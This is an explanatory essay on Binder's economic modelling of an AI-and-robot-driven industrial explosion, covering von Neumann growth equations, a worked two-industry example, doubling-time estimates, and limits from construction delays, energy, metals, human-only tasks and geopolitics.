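The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* presents the general form, in which each activity uses up some goods and produces others. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a version in which each industry makes one good. At the maximum rate all industries grow in step, and if all capital wore out at the same rate, their output would satisfy

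(I − A − δB)x = gBx

- x is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- A is a table of the goods that each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of output, such as the electricity in aluminium.
- B is a table of the capital that each industry must own to produce a dollar's worth of output a year, such as machines and buildings.
- δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged when it multiplies it.
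- g is the growth rate.

The left side is the output that remains after industries replace the goods they used up and the capital that wore out. The right side is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Equipment loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings only 2–4%, so instead of δB, Binder uses a separate table of what each industry has to replace.

The following example has two industries and invented numbers. One industry makes machines, including robots and buildings, and the other supplies materials and energy.

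| Needed for each $1 of yearly output | Machine industry | Materials and energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and energy used up (A) | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines it must own (B) | $0.50 | $1.50 |

A tenth of all machines wear out each year, so δ is 0.1. Suppose the machine industry makes $100 worth of machines a year. It uses up $40 worth of materials and energy. The other industry must produce $50 worth, because it uses up $10 worth itself. Together they own $50 + $75 = $125 worth of machines. Replacing worn-out machines takes $12.50 of the new output, which leaves $87.50 for growth:

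g = 87.5 / 125 = 0.7 a year

The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about one year. If producing materials and energy took twice as much equipment, the industries would own $200 worth of machines, growth would fall to 0.4 a year, and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years. The machine industry would be no less productive, but the whole system would grow more slowly because it also depends on the industry that supplies materials and energy.

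### About one doubling a year

Binder solved the same problem for 398 industries, adding one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it. The wartime column allows for maintenance and other normal downtime, while the last column is a theoretical limit.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as in a wartime emergency | Every plant runs every hour of the week |
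|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| A typical economic model of how much people consume | 26 months | 15 months |

In a separate example, Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to people.

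These results assume a $30,000 robot that works almost continuously and replaces about four full-time employees. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. Binder's article says that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, which seems inconsistent with his own figures. Robots working at a quarter of human speed would still be affordable, because using four times as many robots costs less than paying ten times as much for each one. The calculation does not account for robots that need regular human help.

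Robot factories would make up only 1.4% of the output of this economy, and data centres 0.5%. Machinery would grow from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from about 5% to almost 20%. Most of the work would be making machines, metals and buildings, so the price of a robot affects the result less than one might expect.

The result also holds elsewhere. A less detailed calculation, which assumes free labour and plants running as they do now, gives doubling times of 1 to 1.8 years for the United States and 15 other rich countries. That range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures Binder considers unreliable.

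In Part 3, Binder lowers the estimate to between four and eight months without assuming any new inventions. Factories without people don't need offices or payroll departments. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. They could also return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. Binder imagines a steel mill that had fifty workers in 1947, but five workers and far more machinery in 2017. These changes would make the economy more dependent on cheap, reliable robots, and Binder is unsure how much equipment engineers could eliminate.

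### The slow start

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow at these rates. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how the United States could change that mix. In the model, a planner divides investment among 71 industries while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small and the planner can quickly direct more resources to them. Utilities, mostly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital.

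| Utilities output compared with today | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Construction delays would lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. If people also consumed half of all output, and new capital took six months on average to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If only 30% of output were invested and the delay were a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

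If plants run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. If the number then doubles about once a year, the United States alone would have a billion robots roughly ten years after full automation. This growth is fast by historical standards, but slower than a yearly doubling time might suggest.

Binder also gives a simpler calculation. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output each year into a new industrial sector that robots run, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. The time until it doubles the economy's total output is

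t = ln(1 + gk / s) / g

where k is the value of the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, t is about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it is about twelve. Investing 130 times less therefore costs about seven years, because most of the growth comes from the new sector's own output.

Real investors would do worse than Binder's planner, who knows what every industry will need and never builds the wrong factory. On the other hand, companies may already have built many more chip plants and power stations by the time full automation arrives. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about this work. Someone who reposted it commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, because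 the calculation assumes full automation from the start.

### Mines and power stations that take years

Waiting becomes expensive in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every year, resources tied up in a half-built power station for two years could have grown fourfold elsewhere. In Binder's one-industry version, capital that produces r times its own value a year, after an average delay of L years, grows at a rate g that satisfies

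g = r × e^(−gL)

| Average delay | Capital makes 0.8 times its value a year | Capital makes 3.2 times its value a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 11 months |

The entries are doubling times. Making capital four times as productive makes the economy double four times as fast if there is no delay, but only twice as fast if there is a two-year delay. Delays are therefore a modest problem for yearly doublings but a serious one for doublings every few weeks.

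The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, which would count as a delay of about three months. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months.

Mines can take much longer, but output can still double every year even if a mine takes three years to build. Companies can start building eight times as much mining capacity as they need now, so that it is ready when demand has grown eightfold. They can afford to do this because mining is only about 1% of output. But exploration and planning can take more than a decade, so the first new mines would have to use deposits that companies have already found.

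Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chip production would be a tighter limit, because the industry is complicated and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital in his model and that chipmakers could build more plants in advance. But he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that a broader industry category could hide a shortage. His model also assumes that an AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, he expects that growth could slow severely, though not for long.

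### Energy and raw materials

The supply of most metals would not slow growth much. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much capital per tonne, the economy's doubling time would rise only from about 10.5 months to 11, according to Binder.

Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has ever been mined. In an economy ten times today's size, miners would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper, at roughly three times the capital cost per tonne. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium is far more plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical equipment, although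 motors that use it are about 30% larger.

Oil and gas are a bigger problem. If extracting them took ten times as much capital, the doubling time would rise to about 20 months. Building an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Running everything on electricity would avoid this problem but require more capital. Excluding construction delays, Binder estimates a doubling time of about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. He agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure, which uses prices expected in 2030, is too optimistic for today's methods. In his later article, Binder says an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than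 one to double.

Energy also limits how fast later doublings could be. A typical silicon solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make. An economy running only on such panels could not double in much less than eight months, even if nothing else limited its growth. Doublings in days or weeks would require panels that take far less energy to make.

### Jobs that robots can't do

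If robots can do 19 of every 20 tasks, Binder points out that the people freed from those tasks could all move to the remaining one. Production could then grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of people. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

The arithmetic is right if everyone can do the remaining work. If that work required years of training, or if many people preferred to stay in jobs such as teaching and nursing, perhaps only a quarter of workers would be available. Production could then grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings. Growth would also be limited to fivefold if everyone could do the remaining work but robots could do only four tasks in five.

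Economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They calculated that US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines improving at the rate they actually did. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did.

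This shows how much Binder's argument depends on machines continuing to take on new tasks. It doesn't refute him, because he expects them to do so. If robots made every part of a gearbox except one, and only people could make that part, faster robots would soon stop increasing the number of finished gearboxes. Several industries may each depend on people for a different task, and workers who can do one of these tasks may be unable to do another.

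### Who would want so much, and who could refuse it?

Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled so quickly. The first few doublings could go toward raising living standards. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on new products, or on competition between companies and governments. Two countries might both keep building because neither wanted the other to have a larger industrial base for making weapons. If both doubled their output every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times the output of its rival.

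Governments could still decide against this, though Binder expects production to move to wherever it is allowed. Even if the United States and China both refused, they could prevent it only by stopping every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI that controls them.

His simpler growth calculation somewhat supports this argument. A country that could invest only 0.1% of America's output each year would need about twelve years to build a robot-run economy as large as America's is now. But that assumes it could buy machine tools, chips and power equipment abroad until it could make its own. Only a few countries make the most advanced of these, and if they agreed not to sell them, they could delay a small country for much longer than a ban at home would delay a large one.
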